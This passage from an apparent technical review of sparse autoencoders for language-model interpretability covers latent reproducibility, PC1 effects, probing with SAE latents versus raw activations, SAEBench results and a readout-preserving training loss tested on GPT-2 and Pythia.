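For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of variance outside PC1 (1 − w₁) is about 0.0011. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. PC1's large share of the variance could also be why L0 had so little effect on variance explained in He and colleagues' Qwen3 study, although they did not test for this. The problem is smaller when researchers first scale each token's activation vector to a standard length, as Chaudhry and colleagues did.

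The same direction makes it hard to tell which latents matter. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. They then retrained the SAE from a different random start and counted two latents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in the second run. In the most affected models, between 19 and 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents would have had no match.

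Suppose, for example, that an activation is 10v, where v is the direction of PC1, and that u is perpendicular to v. One latent with direction v and value 10 reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents with directions (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2 and values of 7.07 each, because their u parts cancel. Both solutions work equally well for a TopK SAE with room for two latents, and u could be almost any perpendicular direction, so each training run can find a different pair. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves 5v − 5u or 5v + 5u, which gives the model a large component along u that its own activations never contained. In four models, removing only the parts of the top latents outside PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the average rise in loss. Much of the latents' apparent importance therefore comes from how the SAE builds its reconstruction rather than from what the model represents.

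An L1 penalty does distinguish the two solutions, since the single latent has a total activation of 10 and the pair has 14.1. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that matched across runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error. But reproducible latents are not necessarily correct, and most of the new top 50 were still partly aligned with PC1.

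Their preferred fix is to subtract PC1 from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add PC1 back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the matching share of the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside PC1 fell by up to 33.9%, and damage in the insertion test fell by up to 44%. But for probes with 20 latents as inputs, average accuracy on four text classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

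Delisle and Tan trained each SAE on only 5 million tokens, which may affect how reproducible its latents are. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. By a strict criterion, 2% of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference by 25 million tokens, and probes on a single latent did about as well regardless of the number of training tokens. An SAE's reconstruction and probe scores can therefore level off long before its latents stop changing.

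### Probes on latents and on activations

An SAE could make information easier or harder to read. The reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of latents, so a linear readout of the full code can reproduce any linear readout of ĥ. It could even do better than a linear readout of the original activations, because the encoder is non-linear. For example, a latent that fires only when x₁ and x₂ are both high helps make their XOR readable. But the code loses whatever the SAE fails to encode, and a probe restricted to a few latents has access to even less.

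In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAEs to help probes most when training data are poor. If a few latents correspond to the concept, a probe using only those should overfit less. They collected 113 two-class datasets for tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

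For each dataset, the probes used the last token's activations. The sparse autoencoder probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The baseline probes were fitted to the original activations and included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbors, decision trees and a small neural network. Each probe was scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

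Someone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will find some that beat the baselines by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method, once from the baselines alone and once from the baselines plus the SAE probes, and compared the two choices on test data. When the validation data were unreliable, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

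| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | SAE probe chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average score slightly lower |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No average improvement |
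| Shifted test data | Eight datasets, e.g. with a different language in the test | SAE probes often generalized worse |

The slight fall under standard conditions could be partly due to choosing among more methods, since each added method is another chance to pick a probe that did well on the validation data by luck. The direct comparisons don't have this problem. In every condition, logistic regression did better than SAE probes when averaged over datasets.

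The number of latents in the SAE hardly mattered, but probes did better with a higher L0 and with more latents as inputs. The sparser codes from these SAEs were therefore less readable. Some latents also generalized badly. On two of three tasks with shifted data, a probe on the single latent whose description best fitted the task had a higher AUC than a probe on eight latents, by 0.024 and 0.052. One of the eight latents used to detect the phrase "living room" apparently responded to scientific equipment.

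In a post about the paper, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Results from SAEBench, a collection of tests that has become the standard benchmark for SAEs, support this. Besides reconstruction, it measures

- how well a concept can be predicted from a few latents;
- how much absorption occurs;
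- whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent fires;
- whether setting some latents to zero removes one concept or skill and leaves others intact.

According to Delisle and Tan, SAEBench found that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably improve concept detection, the separation of concepts or the quality of descriptions. They also cite a 2026 study by Chanin, which found that several benchmark measures are noisy or fail to track how many true features an SAE has recovered, so small differences in these scores mean little.

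### Known and unknown concepts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. Probes on SAE latents did worse than linear probes on the activations, which were accurate and took little compute. The SAE probes did help the team find misleading cues in the training data. Removing these cues may have improved the linear probes too, making the comparison harder for the SAEs.

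Smith and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working correctly while the linear probe combines many concepts. Or the model may represent the concept, but the SAE failed to learn it. They decided to give basic SAE research lower priority, citing this result and other teams' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge.

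The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that generalize much better than dense ones. In his view, the probing experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, so a negative answer is not specifically a fault of SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that the large gap implied that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks's point has some force, because a sparse readout can lose accuracy even on good features, as Wong and colleagues found for the scenes in Places-10. But it doesn't explain why wider choices of latents and higher L0 kept improving the probes of Kantamneni and colleagues.

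Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for instance to remove those that represent gender from an occupation classifier when no gender labels are available. An SAE-based method did this successfully. He later became less confident in the result because deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

*Position* (2025) urges researchers to use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, but accepts that SAEs may be less effective for concepts known beforehand. Probing and steering start with a concept that somebody has already thought of and can supply labels or examples for, whereas discovery finds the concept. For example, a researcher without a list of candidates might look for latents that predict a health outcome or reveal which irrelevant cues a classifier relies on.

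This reply is sound but incomplete. The DeepMind team agreed that generating hypotheses was the most promising use, but Kantamneni and colleagues could also find misleading cues and poor-quality datasets with simpler methods. Some latents also change from one training run to the next, so a second run may suggest different concepts. A researcher can test a suggested concept on new labeled data, so a false lead mainly wastes time. Concepts that the SAE missed are harder to deal with because the researcher has nothing to test.

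### Equal error, different readouts

Two SAEs with the same L0 and the same reconstruction error can preserve different information. Deshpande proves this with two inputs whose activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both SAEs have an L0 of 1 and a squared error of 0.25.

Suppose we refit a ridge readout to each reconstruction, with nλ = 1. For a target of 1 on either input, a readout of the original activations returns 0.5. A readout of the first reconstruction returns 0.69 on the first input and 0.5 on the second, while a readout of the second reconstruction returns 0.5 on the first and 0.69 on the second. Each SAE preserves one readout exactly and distorts the other, but both score the same on the usual measures.

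Deshpande therefore added a term to the training loss that compares the two operators:

loss = α · (relative reconstruction error) + γ · ‖(K_X − K_X̂)Y‖² / ‖K_X Y‖² + sparsity term,

where X holds the activations, X̂ the reconstructions, and Y a set of random targets. The new term measures how far the predictions of refitted readouts change. It can't replace the reconstruction error, because K stays the same when the activations rotate. A rotated reconstruction would keep every readout but give the rest of the frozen network an input it can't use.

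The readout term also weights patterns in the activations differently from squared error. With nλ = 1, omitting a pattern of strength 10 adds 100 to the squared error and 0.98 to the readout term, while omitting one of strength 3 adds 9 and 0.81. Very strong patterns therefore count for little more in the readout term than moderately strong ones. Deshpande proves that if the reconstruction were limited only in its number of dimensions, and all targets were equally likely, the best choice would still be to keep the strongest patterns, as with squared error. Any difference in which patterns are kept must then come from something else, such as sparsity or a preference for certain targets.

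He tested such a preference on synthetic data in which some weak features mattered for the task. Training with targets drawn from those features reduced the distortion of new targets of the same kind by about a quarter compared with ordinary training. Distortion fell in all ten runs, and reconstruction did not get worse. But the method only works if the family of targets to protect is known in advance.

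The main experiment used GPT-2 small with no preferred targets. Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on the residual stream after block 8, using 100 million tokens. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 32. The two SAEs in a pair had the same starting weights and were trained on the same tokens in the same order, but only one had the readout term. He compared them on held-out activations.

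| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in readout distortion (%) | 10.61 | 11.38 | 10.84 |
| Accuracy on indirect objects (percentage points) | −2.39 | −0.88 | −1.51 |

Reconstruction error was slightly lower with the readout term in all three pairs, by at most 0.31%, and L0 was about 31 for both kinds of SAE. The size of the gain partly reflects how Deshpande chose γ. In shorter trial runs, he looked for the smallest value that cut distortion by at least 10% while keeping reconstruction error within 1%. A larger γ cut distortion by about 24% but raised reconstruction error by about 7%.

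The readout term improved preservation on average, but across a large set of random targets it clearly helped 67% to 69%, clearly hurt 9% to 10%, and made no clear difference for the rest. These targets are arbitrary lists of numbers, so the percentages do not measure how many meaningful concepts benefited.

When the reconstructions were inserted into GPT-2, the network's predictions on ordinary text were slightly closer to the originals with the readout term than without it. In the indirect-object task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. GPT-2 is correct on 99.66% of the prompts with its own activations. Its predictions on this task were less accurate with the readout term than without it, even though the SAE trained with the term preserved more readouts on average and reconstructed the activations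 at least as well. A readout can be refitted to changed activations, but the network's later layers have fixed weights.

The latents also did not become better detectors of single concepts. Deshpande trained one pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M and fitted five-latent probes to 113 labeled tasks in 60 families. The average AUC was 0.004 lower with the readout term (95% interval: 0.001 to 0.007 lower). Probes on the full code scored about the same for both SAEs. Such a tiny difference from one pair is weak evidence of harm, but it counts against the idea that preserving readouts concentrates concepts in a few latents.

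The positive result comes from three paired runs at one layer of one small model. Single pairs at another layer of GPT-2 and in Pythia showed reductions in distortion of about 9% or more, but these pairs did not get the full set of checks. The confidence intervals cover uncertainty in evaluating these particular SAEs, not variation across new training runs. Because K gives predictions only for the inputs used in the fit, the reduction in distortion does not directly measure how accurately a probe on the reconstruction would label new text.
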